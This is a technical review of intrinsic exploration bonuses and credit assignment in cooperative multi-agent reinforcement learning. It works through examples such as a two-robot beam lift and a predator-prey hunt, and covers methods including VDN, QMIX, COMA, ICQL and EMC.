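# Intrinsic reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning: unreliable shared signals and credit assignment

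## Background: teams with rare rewards, exploration bonuses and the question of who earned them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number called a reward, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once, such as a group of robots or the units on one side of a strategy game. In a cooperative task, the whole team receives one reward. If the task rarely gives a reward, the agents can act for a very long time with nothing to learn from. Designers often therefore add an intrinsic reward, or bonus, which the learning system computes for itself and which is usually high where a situation is new or surprising. The reward from the task itself is called the extrinsic reward.

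These bonuses come from work on single agents, where they often help a great deal. They are harder to trust in a team, and explaining exactly why requires some technical background.

### Two robots in a building

Suppose two robots search a damaged building for a survivor. Each robot has one camera and cannot see what the other sees. A fallen beam blocks the room where the survivor lies, and both robots must lift it together. The team receives a reward only when a robot reaches the survivor.

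Researchers usually model such a task as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) lists its parts. There is a set of agents (the robots) and a set of states (the building, the beam, the survivor and both robots' positions, exactly as they are). Each agent has its own actions, such as turning left or lifting. A transition function gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, and an observation function gives the probability of what each agent then sees. A single reward function turns the state and the joint action (all the agents' actions together) into one number for the whole team. A discount factor makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

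An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The robot can rarely tell where it is from one camera image, since two corridors may look alike, so the policy normally uses the agent's whole history of observations and actions. A Q-value is the expected total discounted reward from taking a certain action now and following a given policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value. Algorithms that learn Q-values commonly store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it, so they can make many updates from one trip through the building.

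Finding the best set of policies is very hard. In the worst case, Amato notes, the computation needed for an exact solution grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, compared with polynomially when a single controller sees the whole state. In practice, the problem is easier because training mostly happens in a simulator, where nothing has to stay hidden. Under centralized training with decentralized execution, the learning algorithm may use the true state, every agent's actions and any other available information, while each finished policy uses only its own agent's observations. Amato knows of no formal definition of the term, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach to cooperative learning and as a design principle that many different algorithms follow.

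### Why random search fails

A learning agent has to explore, and it usually does so with an ε-greedy policy, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. This works poorly when a team must coordinate, because the agents rarely all pick the right actions by chance. If success requires each of $n$ agents to pick one particular action out of $k$ at the same step, and all of them choose at random, the chance of success is $1/k^n$. For four agents with five actions each, that is $1/5^4 = 1/625$, or 0.16%. With a fifth agent, it falls to 1 in 3,125. If the four agents must succeed two steps in a row, it is 1 in 390,625.

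Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are calculated for agents that always act at random. If ε = 0.1 and no agent yet prefers the action the team needs, each agent takes that action with probability 0.1/5 = 0.02, and all four take it together about once in 6.25 million steps. They also have to be standing next to the beam. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that a team has to coordinate its exploration over joint actions, which it can't do by adding random noise to each agent separately.

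A single agent can fail to find a reward simply because it is far away. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room and 0 otherwise. The agent did not find the goal in any trial with the extrinsic reward alone, but when a curiosity bonus was added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

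### Paying for novelty

The standard method trains the agent on $r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t$, in the notation of *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), where $e_t$ is the extrinsic reward at step $t$, $i_t$ is the bonus, and $\beta$ is the bonus's weight. The bonuses that team methods build on were all introduced before 2020.

The simplest exploration bonus counts visits and gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a state that the agent has visited $N$ times, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. But camera images almost never repeat exactly, so in a realistic environment nearly every count would stay at one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) proposed pseudo-counts, which come from a model of how probable each observation is and treat a state that resembles familiar ones as partly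 visited.

Prediction-error bonuses, often called curiosity, grow with the error of a model that predicts what the agent will observe next. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) predicted learned features instead of raw pixels. They trained those features on the task of inferring which action the agent had just taken, so details with no bearing on the agent's actions should drop out.

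Random network distillation (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 2018) computes a bonus without predicting the future. One neural network with random, frozen weights turns the current observation into a list of numbers, and a second network trains to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent has met so far. The bonus is the second network's remaining error, which is large for observations unlike the earlier ones. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game whose rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms of the first level. However, the bonus is a vaguer signal. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the error is not a visit count, and that how fast it falls depends on how the second network happens to train.

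Prediction error has a well-known weakness, the noisy-TV problem. If an agent earns a bonus for failed predictions, a television showing random static gives it an incentive to keep watching, because no model can learn to predict static and so the bonus never fades. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues tested this by adding a TV to the nine-room maze, with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long enough training.

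According to the paper on random network distillation (RND), a prediction can fail because the model has seen few similar examples, because the outcome is random, because the model lacks necessary information or is too simple, or because training has not found a good fit. Only the lack of examples indicates novelty. Burda and colleagues argue that RND removes randomness and missing information as sources of error, since the frozen network's output depends only on the current observation. That is true of the prediction target, but random pictures still give the agent a stream of new observations. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an RND agent with one using a goal-conditioned method, SGCRL, in a building with a noisy-TV room. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in that room. Its task success fell modestly with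 the TV present, by about 11%, compared with 8% for SGCRL.

For a team, missing information is probably the bigger problem. If robot B opens a door while robot A is looking elsewhere, A's model mispredicts the corridor and A receives a bonus, even though nothing random has happened. Pathak and colleagues list other agents, along with shadows and moving objects, among the distractions whose motion is hard to predict and irrelevant to the agent's goals. A teammate's motion is hard to predict but often highly relevant, so a filter that discards it would remove information the team needs.

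### Who earned the reward

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's action contributed to a reward that the team received. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) illustrate what happens without it with a two-player soccer team that learns from goals scored. Once one player becomes the better shot, the team does worse on average when the other player shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. They call this the lazy agent problem.

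The main answers to the problem date from 2018 or earlier, and a small example shows how they differ. It treats the beam as a one-step task with invented payoffs: +10 if both robots lift, −10 if only one does (the beam slips), and 0 if neither does. Each robot has five actions, one of which is lifting.

In independent Q-learning, each agent learns the value of its own actions from the team's reward and treats its teammates as part of the environment. While B still acts at random, it lifts one time in five, so lifting is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 to A, and any other action is worth −2. A learns not to lift. B learns the same, which lowers the value of lifting to nearly −10. With a partner that always lifted, lifting would have been worth +10. From A's side the environment is non-stationary because B is learning too, even though the beam hasn't changed. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues,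 2018) notes that independent Q-learning therefore has no guarantee of converging, even with unlimited exploration, but calls it a surprisingly strong benchmark in practice.

Value factorization trains the agents' value functions together. The value-decomposition networks (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues assume that the team's Q-value is approximately a sum of one function per agent:

$$Q_{tot} \approx Q_A + Q_B$$

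Training fits the sum to the team's reward and uses the error to adjust both functions. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) interprets this as learned credit assignment, in which an agent receives credit according to how well its own observations and actions predict the team's return. After training, each robot maximizes its own function, which also maximizes the sum. However, no sum of this form can match the beam's rewards, because the value of both lifting plus the value of neither lifting would have to equal the value of A lifting alone plus the value of B lifting alone. For the beam, the first total is 10 and the second is −20.

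QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network that mixes the agents' values. The network's weights are never negative, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. This monotonic mixture covers many more tasks than a sum does, and QMIX beat both VDN and independent Q-learning in the StarCraft II combat tasks of Rashid and colleagues. It still cannot represent the beam example exactly. Lifting should rank above the alternatives when the partner lifts and below them when the partner does not, but each agent's own function can hold only one ranking at a time. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies whenever an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same step, as it often does in tasks with rare rewards and tight teamwork.

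COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced, takes a different route. A central network, the critic, estimates the value of the joint action during training. Agent $a$ then learns from the difference between that value and a counterfactual baseline:

$$A^a = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u')\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u')\big)$$

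The sum runs over every action agent $a$ could have taken, weighted by its probability under the policy $\pi^a$, while the other agents' actions $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ stay fixed. Suppose both robots lift, and A's policy lifts with probability 0.2. The joint action is worth 10, the baseline is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6, and A's credit is 10 − (−6) = 16. If B had not lifted, A's credit for the same action would have been −10 − (−2) = −8. If the reward would have been the same whatever A did, A's credit is zero.

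An older technique, difference rewards, compared the agent's action with one default action. It usually needed extra simulations, and someone had to choose the default. COMA needs neither, but it depends heavily on the critic's estimates for actions that the agent did not take. Amato observes that newer methods tend to outperform COMA and that few people now use it unmodified. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) still uses COMA's baseline to explain counterfactual credit.

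### Four faults of a bonus in a team

All of these methods try to divide an extrinsic reward, which may be rare but keeps the same meaning throughout training. An exploration bonus adds a second, less reliable reward that the team must also divide.

First, the estimates are inaccurate. Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson (2019), in *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most bonuses are designed to follow $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the visit count, but only roughly approximate the counts in large environments. Partial observation makes the estimates rougher, since one camera image can match many states. Counting joint actions exactly is also impractical, because four agents with five actions each would need 625 counters for every state.

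The novelty estimates also drift during training. Some drift is intended, because a bonus has to fade as observations become familiar. Böhmer and colleagues describe an unwanted kind, which occurs when the bonus depends on the internal representation of a neural network that is still learning. The same observation later produces a different representation, so the old novelty estimates go out of date. Teammates' policies also change over the same period, so the value an agent has learned for an action can become outdated for either reason.

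A place can be novel to one agent and familiar to another. If robot A has never entered the basement and robot B has been there a hundred times, a count bonus is 1 for A and 0.1 for B. *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) gives every agent its own novelty function, which raises the question of whose novelty should determine the bonus. Iqbal and Sha point out that in a search for missing people, sending A into a basement that B has already covered wastes effort, but it may be right in a task where traveling in groups is safer. An individual bonus lets the agents' incentives diverge, while a shared bonus rewards at least one of them for novelty that it did not find.

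The remaining problem is that it can be unclear which agent earned the bonus. If B presses a switch on the ground floor and a door opens upstairs in front of A, which has never seen it open, A makes the novel observation but B's action produced it. An individual bonus for novel observations goes only to A, while a shared bonus goes to both robots and to any third robot idling in the lobby. Böhmer and colleagues point out that several agents may have caused an unexpected outcome, so it is not clear whose action to reinforce. The extrinsic reward could in principle correct the mistake, but in these tasks it may not arrive for thousands of episodes, and until then the agents have only the bonus to learn from.

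## Unreliable bonuses in a predator-prey task, and an extra agent used only in training (2019)

After listing these faults, Böhmer and colleagues built a shared bonus and gave it to a team of independent Q-learners in a hunting task. The team learned faster but never reached the best strategy. They then added an agent that exists only during training. It receives the bonus and does half of the exploring. The agents that will be deployed learn from its experience using only the task's own reward.

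### A bonus from the variance of a regression

The bonus uses an idea from *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017). The last layer of a Q-network is usually linear. The earlier layers turn the input $s$ into a vector of features $\phi(s)$, and the last layer computes the Q-value of action $u$ as the weighted sum $w_u^\top \phi(s)$. If the features are fixed, finding the weights $w_u$ is linear regression, which has a standard formula for the uncertainty of its predictions.

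Take all the past situations in which the agent chose action $u$. Let the rows of a matrix $\Phi$ be their features, and let $y$ be the list of values that the regression has to fit. The least-squares weights are

$$w_u = (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top y.$$

If each entry of $y$ carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance of the weights is

$$(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top(\sigma^2 I)\,\Phi\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1} = \sigma^2(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1},$$

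and the variance of the predicted value in state $s$ is

$$V(s,u) = \sigma^2\,\phi(s)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(s).$$

The bonus is the square root of this variance. The variance does not depend on the values $y$, so the bonus depends only on where the agent has been, not on what it earned there.

If the state features are one-hot, meaning $\phi(s)$ is all zeros except for a 1 in the position for $s$, the bonus is the usual count bonus scaled by $\sigma$. In this case $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is a diagonal matrix with the visit counts $N(s,u)$ on its diagonal, so the variance is $\sigma^2/N(s,u)$ and the bonus is $\sigma/\sqrt{N(s,u)}$.

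Learned features overlap, which lets the bonus generalize. Suppose there are two features and $\sigma = 1$, and the agent has seen the features $(1,0)$ nine times and $(0,1)$ once. Their bonuses are 1/3 and 1. A new input with features $(0.6, 0.8)$ gets $\sqrt{0.36/9 + 0.64} \approx 0.82$, because it partly resembles the familiar input. Whether 0.82 is sensible depends on whether the features capture the right kind of resemblance. O'Donoghue and colleagues expect them to, since a network trained on the task should learn to ignore an irrelevant change of background. But the network learns this only after some training, and a team needs exploration most at the start.

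The formula also treats the features as certain, which O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) proves that uncertainty placed only on the last layer can't be consistent from one time step to the next when there are too many state-action pairs. For the variance, the limit is the square of the number of features. The hunting agents have 64 features, so their limit is 4,096 pairs, and a grid with four hunters and two prey has far more.

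Adding the square root to the reward is itself a problem, because it overstates uncertainty over a chain of steps. Suppose one option gives a single reward with variance $\sigma^2$, and another leads through $H$ steps, each with a reward of variance $\sigma^2/H$. After $n$ tries of each, the two options are equally uncertain, with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. But the bonuses along the chain add up to $H \cdot \sigma/\sqrt{Hn} = \sigma\sqrt{H/n}$, which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. A full hunt lasts 100 steps, so its bonuses would add up to ten times too much. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore add up variances over time and take the square root only when choosing an action.

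They tested the simpler version on 57 Atari games as a comparison. A standard Q-learning agent's median score was 79% of a human expert's without the square-root bonus and 77% with it, although the number of games in which the agent beat the expert rose from 21 to 24 with the bonus. The two versions that added up variances had medians of 95% and 126%. Böhmer and colleagues used the square-root bonus, which had given single agents little benefit.

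### Fitting the bonus to a team

The formula needs a separate matrix for each action. A team would need one for each joint action, which is as impractical as counting joint actions. Böhmer and colleagues instead keep a single matrix and estimate how familiar the next state is, replacing $N(s_t, \mathbf{u}_t)$ with $N(s_{t+1})$. This estimate, which they call only a heuristic, works with any number of actions, but it doesn't depend on which actions led to that state. Two robots that have stood by the fallen beam a thousand times therefore receive almost no bonus for trying a new combination of actions unless the beam moves.

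Each agent also produces its own novelty estimate. To keep the agents' incentives aligned, Böhmer and colleagues give the largest estimate to the whole team. Averaging would dilute one agent's discovery when its three teammates are in familiar places.

The last repair deals with the drift in the network's features. Böhmer and colleagues let old visits fade, so that obsolete features lose their weight, using a small decay constant $\alpha$:

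$$C_t = (1-\alpha)\,C_{t-1} + \sum_a \phi^a(x_t)\,\phi^a(x_t)^\top$$

Here $x_t$ is the input to the value function at step $t$, and $C_t$ takes the place of $\Phi^\top\Phi$. Because old visits fade, the uncertainty never falls to zero. To compensate, they subtract a bias $b_t$ and discard anything below zero. The full bonus is

$$r_t^+ = \sigma\,\max\Big\{0,\ \max_a\Big(\sqrt{\phi^a(x_{t+1})^\top C_t^{-1}\phi^a(x_{t+1})} - b_t\Big)\Big\}.$$

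Some rough illustrative calculations, not taken from the paper, suggest that these repairs have side effects. Suppose the four agents' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. A single agent's estimate is right on average, but the largest of the four errors averages about $1.03s$, and the largest of ten would average about $1.54s$. Taking the maximum therefore inflates the bonus, most of all in places where the estimates are noisiest, which need not be the most novel places. In practice the agents share network parameters, so their errors are probably correlated and the inflation is smaller.

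The decay matters more. In the experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.0002, the bias was 0.01 and $\sigma$ was 1. The hunting grid has 410 cells. Suppose each cell has its own feature, the four agents visit all cells evenly, and the matrix decays once per step. Each step then adds an average of 4/410 of a visit to each cell's count and removes 0.02% of the accumulated count, so the counts level off at $(4/410)/0.0002 \approx 49$. The bonus therefore settles at $1/\sqrt{49} - 0.01 \approx 0.13$ per step, however long training continues. Over 100 steps, with the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, these bonuses add up to about 8.4.

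The two prey in the task are worth 5 and 10, and catching either one ends both the episode and the bonus. In this illustration, a team that wanders for the whole episode does better than one that immediately catches the prey worth 5. Delaying is worthwhile even for the prey worth 10, because waiting one step lowers the value of a guaranteed catch by 1%, or 0.1, and earns a bonus of 0.13.

These figures depend on the number of features. With $d$ features, the average squared uncertainty levels off at $\alpha d/4$, and the independent learners had 64 features, not 410. Their bonus is therefore only about 0.05 per step, or 3 per episode, before the maximum rule raises it. That is still large compared with a prey worth 5. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that the bias could follow the average of past uncertainties, so that only above-average novelty produces a bonus. This would remove most of the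 leftover bonus, but they used a constant bias in the experiment and left adaptive ones to future work.

### The hunt

The four agents hunt on a grid 41 cells high and 10 wide, and each sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. The agents start in the middle, the valley prey (worth 5) in the bottom row, and the mountain prey (worth 10) in the top row. To simulate a slope, half of all upward moves by the agents and the valley prey fail, as do half of the mountain prey's downward moves. Both prey move at random. The team catches one by blocking it on every side, using the grid's edges where possible. The episode ends at the first catch or after 100 steps, so a team that catches the valley prey cannot also catch the mountain prey.

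The slope makes the task hard to explore. Böhmer and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that an existing version of the task needed no directed exploration, since the agents met the wandering prey almost anywhere. On the slope, an agent moving at random takes two steps down for every step up. Its chance of climbing the 20 rows to the top within an episode is less than one in a million.

In learning curves averaged over eight runs, the independent Q-learners improved faster with the bonus than without it, but they did not find the optimal policy in training or in the tests. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that the bonus encourages the agents to explore but distracts them when their policies should be converging.

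They attribute this to the bonus being unreliable. The calculation above suggests another possible cause: the bonus lingers. With this decay, it would linger even if the counts were exact. A run with exact counts and no decay might have distinguished the two causes, but the paper doesn't include one.

### The extra agent

The remedy, Independent Centrally-assisted Q-learning (ICQL), trains a central agent alongside the decentralized agents that will be deployed. Each decentralized agent uses only its own observations, while the central agent observes the true state of the grid and chooses actions for all four hunters.

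To choose among all the joint actions, the central agent uses the same kind of network as COMA's critic, which gives the value of each action for one hunter when the other hunters' actions are fixed. The search starts from the actions the decentralized agents currently prefer, then replaces each hunter's action with the best response to the others. Böhmer and colleagues ran a single round of this search.

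The shortcut finds only a local maximum. In the beam example, if neither robot currently prefers to lift, lifting alone would give −10, so the search stays at a value of 0 and misses the +10 for lifting together. The hunting task doesn't penalize lone attempts, but in a task that does, the central agent could get stuck at the same local maximum as the agents it is supposed to help.

Training then goes as follows.

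1. At the start of each episode, a random draw decides whether the central agent or the decentralized agents control the hunters. Each has a 50% chance.
2. The whole episode goes into a shared replay buffer, which holds the last 200 episodes.
3. The central agent learns from the buffer using the task reward plus the bonus, which now comes from the last layer of its own network. Its updates carry rewards back quickly to earlier steps of the episode, so that it can respond to a newly found area.
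4. The decentralized agents learn from the same episodes by independent Q-learning, using only the task reward.
5. After training, the central agent is no longer needed, and the decentralized agents act alone.

Although the central agent explores better, if it controlled every episode, the decentralized agents would never experience the results of their own mistakes. Böhmer and colleagues point out that a single deviating decision can lead to a sequence of events that is absent from the training data, and the learned Q-values for that sequence may be badly wrong.

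Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied this effect directly in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of identical Q-learning agents on Atari games. One agent played, and the other learned from the same data without acting. The passive agent generally failed to learn well, although the data was good enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents' preferred actions differed in more than 75% of situations on average. The passive agent improved considerably when 10–20% of its data came from its own play, and with a 50/50 mix it matched the active agent.

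This fits ICQL's even split well, although Böhmer and colleagues chose 50% for simplicity and report stable behavior with other values too. The comparison is imperfect because the twins in the Atari study had the same observations and reward, while ICQL's central agent differs from the decentralized agents in both.

That difference creates a problem that Böhmer and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose a prey worth 10 is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the deployed agents can't see which and have time to search only one side. A guess earns 5 on average. The central agent sees the prey and always goes to the correct side, so in its episodes searching either side always earns 10. Agents trained only on those episodes would value a guess at 10. If half of the episodes came from their own guesses, the estimate would fall to 7.5, which is still too high, and they would turn down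 a certain reward of 6 for a guess that earns 5 on average.

This error, whatever its size, did no visible harm in the experiment. ICQL learned faster than independent Q-learning with the bonus. Its performance during training was suboptimal in the same way, because the central agent still pursued the bonus in half of the episodes. In tests, where the decentralized agents acted alone, their performance improved just as fast and showed none of the instability once they had found the mountain prey.

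### How far the result goes

All of this comes from a short workshop paper that reports its results only as curves. Böhmer and colleagues tested one task, which they designed to require exploration. They planned to try ICQL with VDN and QMIX, and on StarCraft combat tasks, but had not done so.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because ICQL both keeps the bonus away from the deployed agents and adds an explorer that sees the true state. Böhmer and colleagues think the extra speed most likely comes from access to the true state. A central agent without any bonus would have been a useful comparison, because it might have found the mountain prey just as quickly. The experiment is decent evidence that deployed agents are better off without this bonus in their reward, but much weaker evidence about whether the bonus is needed at all.

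Later work on single agents fills some of these gaps. In *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) argue that even an accurate bonus biases the policy trained on it for as long as the bonus is above zero. They gave several learners 20 skilled episodes to start with in a 40 × 40 grid with one goal. Plain Q-learning soon went straight to the goal, while the learner with a bonus kept exploring. An agent with separate policies for exploring and for the task explored far more than the one with the ordinary bonus, and its task policy learned as fast as plain Q-learning.

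In theory the bias should disappear as the bonus fades. In *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured the bonus from random network distillation on two simulated robot tasks. It did not fall to zero in either, and in one, a maze, it rose during training. They then trained a second policy from scratch on all the collected data, using only the task reward. On a task where a robot hand moves an object, adding the bonus in the usual way hurt performance, but the second policy scored 61, compared with 23 for the original method without a bonus.

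Mark and colleagues also ran a comparison that the hunting experiment lacked. They retrained a policy from scratch on the same data but left the bonus in its reward, and it did substantially worse than the second policy, which was trained without the bonus. So the gain came from removing the bonus and not just from retraining. The second policy needed a pessimistic algorithm, which avoids assigning high values to actions that are rare in the data. A standard algorithm failed on the same data because its Q-values exploded. ICQL worked with ordinary Q-learning, perhaps because its deployed agents collect half of the data themselves.

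The most detailed study of separate policies is *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021). Its exploration policy learns from the task reward plus the bonus and collects all the data, while its exploitation policy learns from that data using only the task reward. Schäfer and colleagues wanted to make training less sensitive to the size of the bonus and how quickly it fades. A designer can shrink the bonus over time, an option *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes in its definition, but must then choose the rate. Schäfer and colleagues found that a bonus that fades too slowly disrupts training, and one that fades too quickly produces too little exploration.

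They used two small environments. In DeepSea, an agent moves down a grid and has to go right at every step to reach a goal in the far corner, so exploring mostly helps it do the task. In Hallway, the agent has to walk to a goal and stay there. Some versions have empty cells beyond the goal, where the agent may keep exploring, which is close to the hunters' dilemma.

Separate policies coped better with badly chosen bonuses, especially in DeepSea, and in some tasks they reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes. Their advantage was much less consistent in average returns over the whole of training. In the longest hallway with empty cells beyond the goal, the best method with separate policies averaged 0.97 and the best ordinary one 0.64. With the goal at the very end of that hallway, the figures were 0.55 and 1.16, respectively. In the 20-cell hallways, the ordinary methods were slightly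 ahead both with and without the extra cells, so separation did not always help where exploration conflicted with the task.

The version that used Q-learning for the exploitation policy did well in DeepSea but scored around zero or below in every hallway. Schäfer and colleagues think such failures happen because the two policies drift apart, so the data no longer covers what the exploitation policy would do. Penalizing the difference between the policies reduced the instability. ICQL relies on shared control instead of such a penalty.

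None of these studies involves a team. Schäfer's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Exploration in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), presents decoupled reinforcement learning as a single-agent method and covers other techniques for teams, such as letting agents learn from each other's experience.

Other papers did apply the separation to teams. *Strangeness-driven Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Choi and Han, 2022) trains one value function on the task reward alone and a second, which guides exploration, on the task reward plus a bonus. It separates them because the bonus can exceed the task reward early in training, and no single weight keeps the two in balance as the bonus changes. *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also gives each agent a separate exploration policy,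 whereas *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) limits the harm with a constraint on task performance.

*Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest measurement for a team. Its method picks a rarely seen state as a shared goal and gives exploration policies a reward for reaching it, rather than a direct novelty bonus. Separate target policies learn only from the task reward. Both help choose actions, but the exploration policies' share shrinks to zero over training. On a StarCraft battle between two groups of three marines, with no reward until the end, this method won 47.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% for QMIX with a count bonus and 0% for QMIX alone.

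Liu and colleagues found that the success rate fell from 47.7% to 25.4% when they removed only the separate policies and kept the rest of the method. The hunting experiment needed this kind of comparison. But the full method's success rate had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points over five runs, so a drop of 22 points on a single map could partly be luck.

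## One averaged curiosity bonus for the whole team: EMC (2021) and how the credit is split

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced EMC in *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-driven Exploration*. The method adds a shared bonus to the reward that the deployed agents learn from, so value factorization has to divide the bonus among the agents along with the task reward.

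### Curiosity about Q-values

If a prediction-error bonus is based on predicting the global state, every new arrangement of the team earns a bonus, and the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of agents. If it is based on predicting each agent's own observations, it doesn't reflect what the teammates are doing. Zheng and colleagues chose to predict the agents' individual Q-values as a middle option.

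EMC trains two sets of value functions side by side. The first controls the agents and is usually QPLEX, a factorization method less restrictive than QMIX. The second is a plain VDN, used only to generate the bonus.

1. The VDN learns from the task reward alone. It gives each agent $i$ a list of Q-values $Q_i^{ext}(\tau_i,\cdot)$, one per action, where $\tau_i$ is the agent's history of observations and actions.
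2. A predictor network $\tilde Q_i$ learns to reproduce a slowly updated copy of that list.
3. The distance between the two lists is the agent's curiosity. EMC averages it over all $N$ agents:

$$r^{int} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\tilde Q_i(\tau_i,\cdot) - Q_i^{ext}(\tau_i,\cdot)\big\|_2$$

4. The main learner uses $r^{ext} + \beta\, r^{int}$ as its reward, so its one-step target is $y = r^{ext} + \beta\, r^{int} + \gamma \max Q_{tot}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

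Suppose one agent has two actions and its predictor is wrong by 0.3 on the first and 0.4 on the second, so the distance is 0.5. If the predictors of its three teammates make no errors, the whole team receives the average bonus, 0.125, whereas the maximum rule of Böhmer and colleagues would give 0.5.

This is close to random network distillation (RND), except that RND's target network is frozen and EMC's is still learning. An EMC bonus can therefore stay high in a familiar place if the Q-values there keep changing. Zheng and colleagues want this because the VDN learns from the team's reward, so a teammate's behavior can change an agent's Q-values. The bonus should be largest where the agents affect one another. Because the target keeps changing, the bonus depends on how training is going as well as on where the team has been. To make the bonus eventually vanish, they shrink its weight by 10%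 every 200,000 steps, which leaves 35% of it after two million.

The other half of EMC is an episodic memory. Ordinary Q-learning carries a reward back one step at a time, so a success late in an episode takes many updates to affect the values of early actions. The memory is a table of up to a million states that stores the best return the team has ever obtained from each. EMC looks states up by compressing them to four numbers with a fixed random matrix, and it treats states with nearly equal numbers as the same. The stored return of the next state gives a second target, $H = r + \gamma H(s')$, and the loss becomes

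$$(y - Q_{tot})^2 + \lambda\,(H - Q_{tot})^2,$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.1 or 0.01.

A table of best returns leads to overestimated values when returns depend on luck. Suppose an action returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so its average return is 1. The memory stores 10, and the loss is smallest when the estimated value is $(1 + 10\lambda)/(1 + \lambda)$, which is 1.82 for the larger $\lambda$ and 1.09 for the smaller. Zheng and colleagues concede that the memory may cause problems in random environments.

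Na, Seo and Moon (2024), in *Efficient Episodic Memory Utilization of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add that random compression does not place states with similar prospects near each other, so in practice the memory recalls only identical states. They also warn that the memory can keep a team repeating an early, mediocre success, which they say is why EMC had to cut the memory's weight to almost zero on the hardest StarCraft maps.

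### A grid, a hunt and seventeen battles

Zheng and colleagues' first test is an 11 × 12 grid with two agents on opposite sides of a wall. Neither sees the other until it enters an area near the goal. The team receives a reward of 10 if both agents reach their goal cells at the same time and loses $p$ if only one does. With $p = 2$, stepping onto the goal has a positive expected reward only if the probability that the partner arrives at the same moment is above 1/6. Two wandering agents almost never arrive together, so they first learn to avoid the goal.

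Without a penalty, VDN and QMIX solved the grid quickly. With any penalty, every method without a bonus failed. Zheng and colleagues also tested QPLEX with two RND-style bonuses, one for novel global states and one for novel individual histories. Either bonus was enough when the penalty was small. At $p = 2$, in the median of six runs, only EMC found the solution, whether it was built on VDN, QMIX or QPLEX. The bonus for individual histories drew the agents to the area around the goal, but they did not coordinate there. EMC still worked when up to 20% of the agents' actions were random, but it performed poorly at 30% and 50%.

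Another version of the grid added a region that gave random rewards. This experiment compared EMC with a bonus based on the temporal-difference error, the gap between a Q-value and its one-step target. The target includes the latest reward, so random rewards keep the error large, much like a noisy TV. Agents with this bonus lingered in the noisy region, while EMC's agents left it and reached the goal. EMC's bonus compares two functions of the same history, so reward noise affects it only indirectly, through the slow training of the VDN.

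In a hunting task that punishes uncoordinated attempts, all three versions of EMC also did well. The only other method to succeed was a version of QMIX that weights its training data.

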